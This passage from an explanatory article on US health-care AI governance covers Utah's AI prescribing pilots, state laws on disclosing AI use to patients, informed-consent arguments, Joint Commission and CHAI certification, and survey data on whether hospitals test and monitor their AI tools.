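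Patients keep the right to sue. Companies in the programme must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and they can't use their terms and conditions to broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. This puts more of the cost on the company, as the critics of a duty to catch errors would want. But according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Mello found in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. A court would also have to decide what counts as negligence when no person made the decision. It could ask whether the company designed and supervised the system carefully, or whether a careful doctor would have renewed the prescription. The second would be much easier for a patient to argue.

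In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they said the board had learned about only after the fact. The state refused, replying in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for physician oversight. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewals often need individual judgement about overdue tests, side effects and new drug interactions.

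That is true of careful renewals, but doctors aren't always careful. Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors. The AI asks every patient about side effects. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients are safer with the AI than with the renewals they would otherwise get, if any.

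Utah is already extending the idea to first prescriptions. In September 2026 it began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 500 patients daily after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The wrong acne cream usually does less harm than the wrong dose of a blood thinner, so this pilot may carry less risk even though the AI makes a bigger decision. Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 liability analysis, notes that a state can waive only its own rules, and asks whether the software is a medical device that needed FDA review first.

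Medical boards have few tools for such systems because they license people. In May 2026 the FSMB (2026) announced a working group to draft guidelines on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a physician. Utah's slides list licensing the AI itself as one long-term possibility, with FDA evaluation in place of medical school and a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. A board could then suspend a system as it suspends a doctor, but the consequences would be much larger because every patient who depended on the system for refills would be affected.

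## Telling patients that AI is used

Patients who renew a prescription through Doctronic know they are dealing with AI because they answer its questions themselves, but a hospital patient whose record is used to calculate a sepsis score usually has no way of knowing. Texas, California and Colorado have passed laws that require some disclosure to patients, but the laws cover different uses of AI, so the same tool may require a notice in only some of these states.

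### Four statutes

Texas has two of these laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* took effect on 1 September 2025, and HB 149, now part of the state's *Business and Commerce Code*, took effect on 1 January 2026. California's AB 3030, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024), has applied since January 2025. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table covers only the Colorado law's duties for health care providers, which are much lighter than those for other businesses.

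| | Texas SB 1188 | Texas HB 149 | California AB 3030 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment | A provider uses AI "in relation to" a health service or treatment | Generative AI produces a message about a patient's health | A provider uses "advanced technologies", including AI that influences important decisions |
| Timing | Not specified | By the day the service starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency | With each message | Not specified |
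| Form | Not specified | Clear, conspicuous and in plain language; a web link is allowed | A disclaimer, plus instructions for reaching a human | A general notice, which can be part of other notices |
| Exemptions | None for the AI disclosure | None, only the delay for emergencies | Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed; administrative messages | Providers are exempt from most of the act's other duties |
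| Highest penalty | $5,000 per negligent violation, $25,000 if knowing, $250,000 if the violator knowingly used patient data for financial gain | $12,000 if curable, $200,000 if not, and $40,000 for each day a violation continues | Possibly $25,000 per violation for facilities; discipline for doctors | $20,000 per violation under consumer protection law, if that law applies |
| Enforcer | Attorney general; licensing agencies after three violations | Attorney general; licensing agencies on the attorney general's recommendation | Facility licensing authorities and medical boards | Probably the attorney general |

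The California penalty for facilities comes from Wrigley (2024), in *California AB 3030*, because the statute itself only refers to existing enforcement powers.

SB 1188 requires Texas practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all records created with it according to the Texas Medical Board's standards. The act doesn't say how they must tell patients that they use AI. Telling the patient during the visit would probably count, and a line in the clinic's paperwork might too.

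HB 149 is more specific about the form of disclosure but has a drafting problem. Its health care paragraph applies whenever a provider uses AI in relation to treatment, which would cover a sepsis score that the patient never sees. But the required disclosure was written for government chatbots and tells people that they are interacting with an AI system, which a patient with a sepsis score isn't doing. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as covering treatment in which the patient interacts with AI. That reading fits the notice but covers fewer uses than the paragraph's wording does. A cautious Texas doctor would disclose AI use whether or not the patient interacts with it, since SB 1188 covers the sepsis score anyway.

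Patients can't sue under HB 149, but they can complain to the attorney general, who must give the provider 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

Another part of SB 1188 requires any electronic record tool that helps with treatment decisions to include the patient's biological sex. Every such tool in Texas therefore has an input that the federal nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to look for.

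### California's exemption for reviewed messages

AB 3030 covers only generative AI and only messages to patients. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout a chat or video, and at the start and end of an audio message. The law doesn't cover software that reads a scan or calculates a risk. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) confirms that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients about AI either.

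If software drafts a reply to a patient's question about a blood test, for example, the reply needs a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human unless a nurse reads and reviews it first. This exception gives clinics a reason to check messages, and a message that a nurse has checked is arguably the nurse's own.

The exemption works only if doctors review the messages carefully. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, a few of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Under AB 3030, a message like that could reach the patient with no disclaimer, because the statute sets no standard for how careful the review must be.

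### What Colorado gave up

Beyond notices, Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. This included differences in impact as well as in treatment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Justice Department filed motion to intervene in xAI's lawsuit*. The 2026 act dropped this duty, along with mandatory impact assessments and risk management programmes (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*).

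For most businesses, the new act requires a set of procedures instead. A lender that uses AI to help decide on a loan must give notice beforehand and keep records for three years. If it refuses the loan, it must explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the software's answer.

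Hospitals and doctors are exempt from nearly all of these requirements. The act's exemption covers organisations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, except when they make decisions about employment. Health care providers qualify if they operate from a location in Colorado. They must still give patients the general notice. When AI helps decide who gets financial assistance, they must also explain the software's role, the types of information used, and how to request a correction or a human review.

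The exemption also covers "business associates", companies that handle patient data for a hospital, when they are serving that hospital. The act otherwise requires developers to describe their training data and known limitations to deployers and to notify them of important updates. Most companies that sell clinical AI to hospitals handle patient data, so a Colorado hospital can't count on the act to replace the model cards that federal rules will stop requiring in December.

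The act also exempts medical devices under FDA oversight. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the 2024 act lacked such protections or had less developed versions. The 2024 act did exempt some AI recommendations that a clinician must act to implement, but only if they weren't high-risk.

It is unclear how Colorado would enforce the general notice against hospitals. Hospitals are exempt from the section that gives the attorney general the power to enforce the act. The attorney general could probably use a separate provision, which applies to hospitals and makes any violation of the act a deceptive trade practice. But a court might ask why the legislature exempted hospitals from the enforcement section if it wanted the state to enforce the notice.

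Colorado's new AI act protects patients less than its 2024 act would have. Suppose a Denver hospital fills places in a care programme using a cost-predicting score like Optum's. The racial bias in Optum's score has been public since 2019, so the risk was foreseeable. Under the 2024 act, the hospital and the developer would probably have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. From January, state AI law requires the hospital only to tell patients, in general terms, that it uses advanced technologies. The new act does preserve claims under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination. But patients have to discover the discrimination before they can bring a claim, and a general notice won't help them discover it.

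### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The 2024 act never took effect. In December 2025 a presidential order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The order named only one state law, Colorado's (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state, claiming that the law violated its rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

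Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge then suspended enforcement, at the request of all three parties, pending a ruling on xAI's motion to block the law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law on 14 May. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

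An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court can override one, and Congress has considered at least two draft bills this year that would do so. In June, representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed blocking state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the bill as aimed at laws on AI development, so a law about what doctors tell patients might survive. A Senate draft in September would also override state AI laws, but it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither draft appears to have become law, and states have kept legislating.

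### Recording the consultation

AI scribes raise a separate legal problem because they record the patient. In November 2025 Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action in San Diego against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group that uses a scribe made by Abridge. Saucedo alleges that Sharp recorded an appointment in July 2025 without his permission, and that the medical notes falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and agreed to it. He estimates in the complaint that Sharp recorded more than 100,000 patients. No court appears to have decided whether the allegations are true.

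California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. A person recorded illegally can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss, so if all 100,000 patients had a valid claim, Sharp could owe $500 million. Federal law and most states, including Texas, require the consent of only one party, so the doctor's consent is usually enough.

Disclosure laws and recording laws can therefore impose different duties. A Texas doctor may be able to record without asking but may have to disclose the AI under HB 149. A California doctor has to ask before recording, but AB 3030 doesn't require an AI notice on the resulting note, because a note in the record isn't a message to the patient. Asking once, at the start of the recording, would satisfy the recording law in both states and leave proof that the patient agreed.

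### What patients say they want

In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable if their own health care provider relied on AI, but 65% said they would want it used in their own screening for skin cancer. People seem to be more comfortable with particular uses of AI than with the general idea.

In a survey by Platt and colleagues, published in 2024, about 63% of US adults said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about the use of AI in their care. This is good evidence that people like the idea, but respondents didn't have to deal with actual notices. The survey doesn't show how many would still want a notice for each of a dozen tools during one hospital stay, or what they would do differently after reading it.

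Experiments suggest that disclosure slightly lowers people's opinion of the care. Reis and colleagues (2024) gave 2,280 people written medical advice and varied only its stated source. Participants rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told that AI had produced it, alone or with a doctor.

Cavalier and colleagues (2025) tested replies to patients' messages on 1,455 members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system. Participants preferred the AI's replies to those written by people, by about 0.3 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. Telling them that AI wrote the reply lowered satisfaction by about 0.1 points, but most remained satisfied. A clinic that worries about losing patients' trust therefore has little reason to hide that AI wrote routine messages. Disclosure might lower satisfaction more for a cancer diagnosis, which the study didn't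 test.

### Does informed consent require disclosure?

State laws aside, there is an argument that doctors already have a duty to disclose AI:

1. Before treating patients, doctors must tell them whatever a reasonable patient would consider important in deciding whether to accept the treatment.
2. A reasonable patient would consider it important that AI helped produce the recommendation.
3. So doctors must tell patients when AI helped produce a recommendation.

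The first premise is the law in only about half of US states. The other states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would, so the argument fails legally in any of those states where few doctors mention AI, though it could still succeed ethically.

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a patient with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery over monitoring. The doctor explains the operation and its risks but doesn't mention that the recommendation came from an AI system. Cohen concludes that existing US law only weakly supports a duty to disclose this. Informed consent law mostly covers what the treatment involves, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. Doctors also rely on textbooks, colleagues and half-remembered lectures, and nobody expects them to list these for the patient.

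The comparison with a textbook gets weaker as the software does more of the doctor's work. A doctor who reads a textbook still has to apply it to the patient, whereas the system in Cohen's example has already done so. If the doctor adds nothing, the patient is accepting the software's judgement while believing it is the doctor's.

Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, give weight to surveys suggesting that many patients would think differently about AI-guided care. They propose that health care organisations decide what to tell patients tool by tool, according to how much harm an error could do and whether patients could act on the information. Some tools would need no disclosure, some a notice and some the patient's consent.

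In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, Hatherley rejects a general duty to disclose, finding the arguments from risk, rights, materiality and autonomy unconvincing. He also warns that mandatory disclosure could help hospitals and developers avoid responsibility for harm by saying that the patient had been told. Colorado's act partly addresses this danger by stating that compliance is no defence to a violation of other laws.

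Using surveys to support the second premise also has a problem. Some patients would probably think differently about an operation if they knew the surgeon's religion, but the surgeon doesn't have to disclose it. Doctors only have to disclose facts that bear on the patient's interests. The use of AI often does, because it can introduce risks that a doctor working alone wouldn't. Kiener (2021) argues that doctors should sometimes disclose such risks, including systematic bias and a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the patient's circumstances.

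This suggests a narrower second premise, that a reasonable patient would consider AI important when it changes the risks or the alternatives. Someone with dark skin would want to know if the software checking their mole had missed more cancers on skin like theirs. That is much more useful than learning that the clinic uses AI, but the doctor can tell them only if somebody has tested the software on dark skin and published the result.

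### Three tools

The table applies the state laws and the two questions from Mello and colleagues to a sepsis score, a note writer, and software that checks eye photographs for diabetic damage without a doctor interpreting them.

| | Sepsis score | Note writer | Autonomous eye reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Disclosure | Probably disclosure under HB 149 | Disclosure |
| California | No AI notice | No AI notice for the note, but consent to the recording | No AI notice for the reading |
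| Colorado | General notice | General notice | General notice |
| Possible harm from an error | Severe | Usually smaller, but a wrong drug or diagnosis can stay in the record | Loss of sight |
| What the patient could do | Very little | Refuse, or check the note | See an eye specialist instead |

The case for individual consent is weakest for the sepsis score. The score runs continuously, and a patient who refused it would only lose a safeguard. If a nurse responds to an alert and finds signs of infection, the patient can decide about antibiotics based on those signs. But if a doctor recommended a risky treatment mainly because the score was high, the patient would need to know about the score and that most of its alerts are false.

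AI that drafts clinical notes is less likely to cause serious harm, but asking for consent takes only a sentence, and the doctor can type the note if the patient says no. Patients who know that software wrote the draft also have a reason to read it, and they may be the only ones who can tell that it lists a medicine they have never taken.

Disclosure matters most when software checks eye photographs for diabetic disease without a doctor, because patients will assume that a doctor has looked at the images, and they could see a specialist instead. In the trial that led to the first FDA authorisation of such software, published in 2018, the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease, so it missed about one in eight. A useful disclosure would include this figure, a statement that no doctor will look at the images, and an offer of referral to a specialist.

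Suppose software diagnoses a patient from an image, and a language model writes the letter explaining the result. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on the letter if nobody reviews it. The law doesn't apply to the diagnosis, because software that classifies an image isn't generative AI. The patient would learn that AI had written the letter, but not the more important fact that AI had made the diagnosis.

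### The problem with a notice for everyone

A hospital could comply with Colorado's act by adding a sentence to its privacy notice: "We use advanced technologies, including artificial intelligence, in your care." Most patients would sign the notice without reading it. Those who did read it would learn nothing about their own case, because every patient would get the same sentence, whether software had analyzed their scan or only suggested an appointment time.

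This objection is largely right about the sentence, and more notices wouldn't necessarily help. If 15 models processed a patient's record during a three-day stay, 15 notices would make it hard to spot the one that mattered.

A general notice can still do some good if it links to a public list of the hospital's AI tools. The list could state what each tool does, whether a clinician checks its output, how it performed in local tests and whom to ask about it. Few patients would open the list, but journalists, researchers and patients' lawyers would. To write it, the hospital would also have to know what software it was running. None of the three states requires hospitals to publish such a list.

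The hospital could then save individual disclosure for tools that act without a clinician, record the patient or strongly influence a serious decision. It would also have to tell patients when something had gone wrong. A patient whose cancer the software missed needs to know that software read the scan, and a sentence on an admission form two years earlier is not enough. EU law gives some patients a right to an explanation of serious decisions that software strongly influenced. Colorado gives most people a similar right when a company's software contributes to a refusal, but in a hospital the nearest equivalent covers only decisions about financial assistance, and the hospital can choose to give the information in a general disclosure beforehand.

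## Voluntary frameworks and hospital certification

*AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for clinics from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), starts with making an inventory of AI tools. A hospital needs this inventory before it can publish a list of the tools it uses. The advice is voluntary, as is the certificate that the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, now awards to organisations that follow similar advice.

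### From guidance to certificate

Joint Commission and CHAI announced their partnership in June 2025. Joint Commission (2025) said they would promote good practice in AI across more than 80% of US health care organisations and programmes. CHAI (2025) announced their first joint document, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, that September. It is eight pages long. The two organisations describe it as "initial" and "high-level", and say that playbooks and a certificate will follow.

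The playbooks came out on 27 May 2026. According to CHAI (2026), more than 150 people worked on them, and over 100 health care organisations took part. The playbooks contain worksheets, templates and sample policies in eight subject areas.

The Joint Commission launched the certificate a few days later. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any health care organisation can apply, whether or not the Joint Commission accredits it. The standards cover five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training.

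### The seven elements

The guidance of September 2025 has seven elements.

| Element | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Policy and governance | Write rules for AI, put someone with technical expertise in charge, and keep the board informed |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and tell patients about AI |
| Data security | Encrypt data, control access, and limit what suppliers may do with exported data |
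| Quality monitoring | Ask how the developer tested each tool, and keep checking it after launch |
| Blinded reporting | Send details of AI safety incidents, without names, to an independent body |
| Risk and bias | Look for bias before and after deployment |
| Education and training | Train staff to use each tool and recognise its limits |

These are recommendations, and the certificate has its own standards. Tonoc Bonilla (2026), a health care lawyer, explains that applicants must meet criteria on setting up responsible-use processes. One criterion is a written, organisation-wide policy that defines which tools it covers and which uses it permits or prohibits. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) adds that reviewers may look for a solid plan to find and reduce bias, and for support for patient transparency and consent.

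The guidance advises hospitals to find out whether anyone has tested a tool on the population it will serve, and to make sure that it is tuned or tested on local data. Before buying, the hospital should ask whether the developer is willing to do this on a representative sample. The guidance doesn't give a minimum sample size or a required level of accuracy, so testing a sepsis alert on 50 patients would count as local testing, just as testing it on 5,000 would.

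The advice on bias applies "when possible". Hospitals should ask whether the training data were representative and suited to the purpose, whether the developer looked for bias, and whether anyone tested the tool on the groups it will serve. They should then keep auditing the tool. None of these steps directly involves asking what outcome the model was trained to predict, so a hospital could complete them all for a cost-predicting algorithm like Optum's and still overlook its main fault.

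The guidance recommends monitoring tools according to risk, with more frequent checks for those that influence clinical decisions than for those that help with paperwork. Hospitals should name the people responsible, report persistent errors to the supplier, and arrange to hear about updates that might call for an extra check. They can do the monitoring themselves or use a dashboard from the supplier.

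The guidance says patients should be told about AI "when appropriate" if it directly affects their care, and should give consent "where and when relevant". The legal scholars Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) point out in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that these words postpone the hard questions, such as whether every radiology report now needs a disclaimer. A hospital could cite the same sentence of the guidance to justify either answer.

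### Rating a tool's risk

Since monitoring depends on risk, hospitals need a way to rate that risk. CHAI's slides describe a tool that rates software as low, medium or high on a series of questions. Three of these questions show how the tool would treat a sepsis alert.

| Question | Rating for a sepsis alert | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How close is it to the patient? | High | A clinician uses it as part of a broader judgement |
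| Does a person review the output? | Low | A nurse or doctor always decides before anything happens |
| How open are the training data? | High, if the developer shares nothing | The hospital can't see whose records trained the model |

The third question is useful because it counts a developer's failure to provide information as a risk in itself. More tools may score badly on it once the federal model card requirement ends.

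The second is too generous because it gives the best rating to software whose output an expert always reviews. In the experiments by Jabbour and by Dratsch, experts often accepted wrong output. A hospital relying on this rating might monitor a tool less closely because of a safeguard that often fails. A better question would be how often reviewers catch the tool's errors, which a hospital could estimate by having a second clinician assess a sample of cases without seeing the output.

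### What a certificate tells a patient

Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest health network, received the first certificate in July 2026. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) says the Joint Commission reviewed its governance, privacy safeguards, monitoring, staff training, patient education and processes for reducing bias. Patients can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care, but those who don't know about a tool are unlikely to ask. The announcement includes no accuracy results for any of the network's tools.

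The scheme certifies organisations and doesn't validate products, so two certified hospitals could use the same sepsis alert with very different results. One might have run it silently for three months and raised the alert threshold, while the other accepted the supplier's setting after its committee reviewed the paperwork.

Certifying the organisation rather than the software makes sense because developers update their products, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. Performance also varies between sites, as it did even for the improved version of Epic's sepsis model. A hospital with a working process can notice when a tool that performs well elsewhere performs badly on its own wards. But the Joint Commission hasn't checked the software, and patients may reasonably take a certificate for "responsible use of AI" to mean that someone has.

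The certificate may also go mostly to hospitals that were already careful. Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, reports that the network had been refining its AI governance for years. Showing whether the scheme changes anything would require comparing hospitals before and after certification, and the scheme began only in June 2026.

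A rival accreditor, URAC, accredits both developers and users of health care AI. Its first accreditations went to the companies Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*).

### Four other frameworks

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and health care providers on large multimodal models, which can work with text, images and other data. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir et al., 2025), published in the *BMJ*, is a consensus of 117 experts from 50 countries on 30 practices for building and deploying medical AI. The US National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) sets out ten principles and six commitments for everyone in the health system.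 The American Medical Association adopted its *Principles for Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use* in 2023.

| Framework | Testing and bias | Responsibility for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | Hospitals check tools on local data and monitor them | A governance team oversees the tools; liability is left open |
| WHO | Independent auditors test widely used models after release and publish results by age, race or disability | Governments should make sure injured people can get compensation |
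| FUTURE-AI | Developers identify sources of bias and test on outside and local data | Each project should define who is accountable |
| National Academy of Medicine | Everyone monitors performance and works for equity | Accountability should be clear, but the code doesn't assign it |
| American Medical Association | Developers disclose their data, validation and limitations | Developers answer for autonomous AI, and organisations for tools they impose on doctors |

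All five favour testing before use, attention to bias and monitoring afterwards. They differ more on what to tell patients. The American Medical Association wants disclosure when AI directly affects care, access to care or medical decisions, but the disclosure may go to patients, physicians or both. WHO wants those who deploy a model to warn clearly of its known risks. FUTURE-AI focuses more on informing a tool's operators than on informing the patients it affects.

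WHO's auditing proposal is the most demanding because the auditors would be independent, the audits mandatory and the results public. It is also the furthest from being put into practice in the United States because it depends on governments passing laws.

### What the frameworks leave open

None of the five specifies which measure of fairness to use. FUTURE-AI suggests several, including statistical parity (the model flags the same share of each group) and equalised odds (the model has the same sensitivity and specificity in each group). The alert in the worked example near the start of this article satisfies equalised odds, but it fails statistical parity because it flagged 240 of 1,000 people in Group A and 135 of 1,000 in Group B. A developer could therefore follow the advice and report that the same software passes or fails, depending on the measure chosen.

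The frameworks also set no limit on how large a gap is acceptable. A single limit for all software would be too strict for some tools and too lax for others. A five-point difference in missed cancers is serious, but the same difference in a model that predicts missed appointments may hardly matter.

Voluntary frameworks could require each hospital to choose a measure and a limit before it sees the results, and to write down its reasons. The EU AI Act will require something similar of developers. The Joint Commission's reviewers could check whether a hospital had met this requirement without making any clinical judgement. A hospital that had written "we will suspend the tool if sensitivity differs by more than 10 points" would find it harder to explain away a gap of 15 points.

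The frameworks also don't specify who should pay to test a particular tool at a particular hospital. Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to discuss responsibility for monitoring during procurement, so who pays depends on bargaining power. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the developer should pay because it controls the model. Under its proposal, developers would publish machine-readable model cards that hospitals, insurers and accreditors could check continuously. This would make the information cheaper to obtain, but each hospital would still have to find out how the tool performs on its own patients.

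The American Medical Association takes the most definite position on liability, but it also has an interest in the matter because its policy moves liability away from the doctors it represents. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy centre, recommends that health systems define who is responsible for each tool's risks from purchase to retirement. This would help prevent two committees from each assuming the other has tested the model, but it doesn't settle what the hospital can recover from the developer after an injury.

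Reporting checklists have a narrower purpose. TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they publish a study of a prediction model, including where the data came from, how they handled fairness, and how well the model performed. Similar checklists exist for clinical trials of AI (CONSORT-AI), early tests in hospitals (DECIDE-AI) and language models (TRIPOD-LLM). Like the STANDING Together recommendations on datasets, they call for disclosure, so a study can report every item and still describe a bad model. They mainly help readers notice what is missing. Journals can insist on them, but when Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) reviewed 152 studies of machine learning models, a typical article reported only 39% of the items in the earlier version, TRIPOD.

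### How many hospitals test their tools

Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used AI or other predictive models. Among the users, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. At least 17% of users had therefore tested for accuracy but not for bias, even though collecting the scores and outcomes for an accuracy test is most of the work of testing for bias.

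Hospitals were more likely to have tested models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to health systems or built their own models. Poorer hospitals may therefore use software that nobody has checked on patients like theirs, who are often the worst represented in the training data.

The federal survey for 2024 gives higher figures. Chang and colleagues report that, among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% had tested at least some models for accuracy, 74% had tested at least some for bias, and 79% had monitored or evaluated some after launch. The figure for bias was 44% in 2023, but part of the increase may come from hospitals that had tested only a few models.

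The 2024 survey also found that 86% of hospitals belonging to a system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Independent hospitals are therefore exposed to fewer faulty models, but they also miss the benefits of good ones and have had less practice telling the two apart.

All these figures come from hospitals' own answers, and the surveys didn't define an adequate test. CHAI claims in its slides, without giving a source, that fewer than 30% of health systems have a formal framework for governing AI. This could be consistent with the federal figures, because a hospital can test a model without a general policy on when to do so. But CHAI offers governance frameworks, so it has a reason to emphasise the shortage.

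### Who writes the standards

Critics say industry has too much influence over the scheme. They fear that CHAI, a coalition with many industry members, could entrench the largest companies and become an unofficial regulator. CHAI once planned a network of private laboratories that would test algorithms for hospitals. Palmieri and colleagues report that the Biden administration supported the idea and the Trump administration opposes it.

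CHAI replies that clinicians founded it, that anyone can join, and that its more than 3,000 members include patient advocates and universities. But open membership doesn't give everyone equal influence, since a large company can send staff to every working group and a patient group may have one volunteer. CHAI also says that its "Governance Platform Partners" will match their products to the playbooks, so some companies stand to sell software that helps hospitals follow the advice.

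Still, the published guidance doesn't obviously favour large developers. It advises hospitals to ask developers for validation data, bias tests and model cards, and to reserve the right to audit them. The stronger complaint is that the work falls to hospitals. Nearly every recommendation is addressed to them, and the document expressly isn't meant to direct how developers build their tools. If a developer doesn't supply a model card that a hospital requests, only the hospital's certificate is at risk.

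### The cost for small hospitals

Palmieri and colleagues note that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that such hospitals may lack the expertise and budget for an independent bias audit. In Healthcare Innovation's *AI Vendors Weigh in on Governance and Regulatory Issues*, Troy Bannister, founder of Onboard AI, said hospitals' main objection to the guidance was that they couldn't set up monitoring for every tool.

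The Joint Commission and CHAI anticipated this objection. Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, reports that the Joint Commission's leaders designed the certificate to work for small rural clinics as well as major systems. Under the guidance, hospitals should concentrate on the riskiest tools and use existing safety committees where they can. CHAI's materials are free, and CHAI acknowledges in its slides that small clinics have little power to negotiate with suppliers. It suggests that they share services with other clinics and refers them to sample contract terms from two large health systems, Mercy and Kaiser Permanente.

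Free templates reduce the cost of writing a policy, but they don't provide a statistician or more patients. The hospital with 3,000 stays a year, described earlier, had about 20 sepsis cases from a minority group and a margin of error of roughly 21 points. No policy can narrow that margin. If 25 such hospitals added up their results, they would have 500 cases, and the margin would fall to about 4 points:

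1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.04

Examples of rural hospitals that manage AI well can mislead because the hospitals may belong to large systems. In a discussion published by the American Hospital Association (2026) and sponsored by Microsoft, a leader at Essentia Health describes a governance committee, a risk-based review and a small group that makes the final decision on each tool. About 85% of the area Essentia serves is rural, but it is a large system with its own legal and compliance teams. An independent hospital with 25 beds may have one person doing all of this work alongside another job.

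Palmieri and colleagues also question whether thousands of hospitals should repeat the same work. If 500 hospitals each spend 80 hours testing the same product, the total is 40,000 hours, or about a year's work for 20 people. Hospitals rely on state licensing instead of examining every doctor's competence from scratch, but AI has no comparable licensing body.

Central testing could establish how the developer defined the outcome and how well the model works for small patient groups, the questions a small hospital is least able to answer. The hospital would still need to count its own alerts, because their number depends on its patients, its records and the threshold it chooses. That is a much smaller job, and it seems fair to expect a small hospital to do it for its riskiest tools.

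### No penalty for ignoring the guidance

A hospital that ignores the scheme keeps its licence, its accreditation and its right to bill insurers. The American Medical Association states in its principles that voluntary compliance with AI standards isn't enough.

Defenders of a voluntary approach can point to incident reporting, where the threat of punishment may do harm because staff are more likely to report a near miss if the report can't be used against them. The guidance therefore recommends confidential reports to an independent organisation, which can look for patterns across hospitals and share what it finds. In August 2026 the patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

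This is a good argument for protecting people who report mistakes, and their reports may reveal a fault that no single hospital would recognise. But the reports can't show how common the fault is. Ten reports about one bleed detector might mean that it is dangerous, or that many conscientious hospitals use it. Many failures will also go unreported because nobody connects them with the software. When a sepsis alert doesn't go off, staff see a patient get worse and may never look up the score.

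The argument is also weaker for local testing than for reporting. People need encouragement to disclose honest mistakes, but a hospital that skips testing a high-risk tool has saved money by leaving the risk with its patients.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The quickest way to make the guidance binding is to put it in a contract. A hospital can require its supplier to provide validation data, give notice of updates and accept audits, and can sue if the supplier signs and then refuses. The guidance also suggests penalties for suppliers that break agreements on data use. A health system that buys a small hospital can impose the same policies on it directly.

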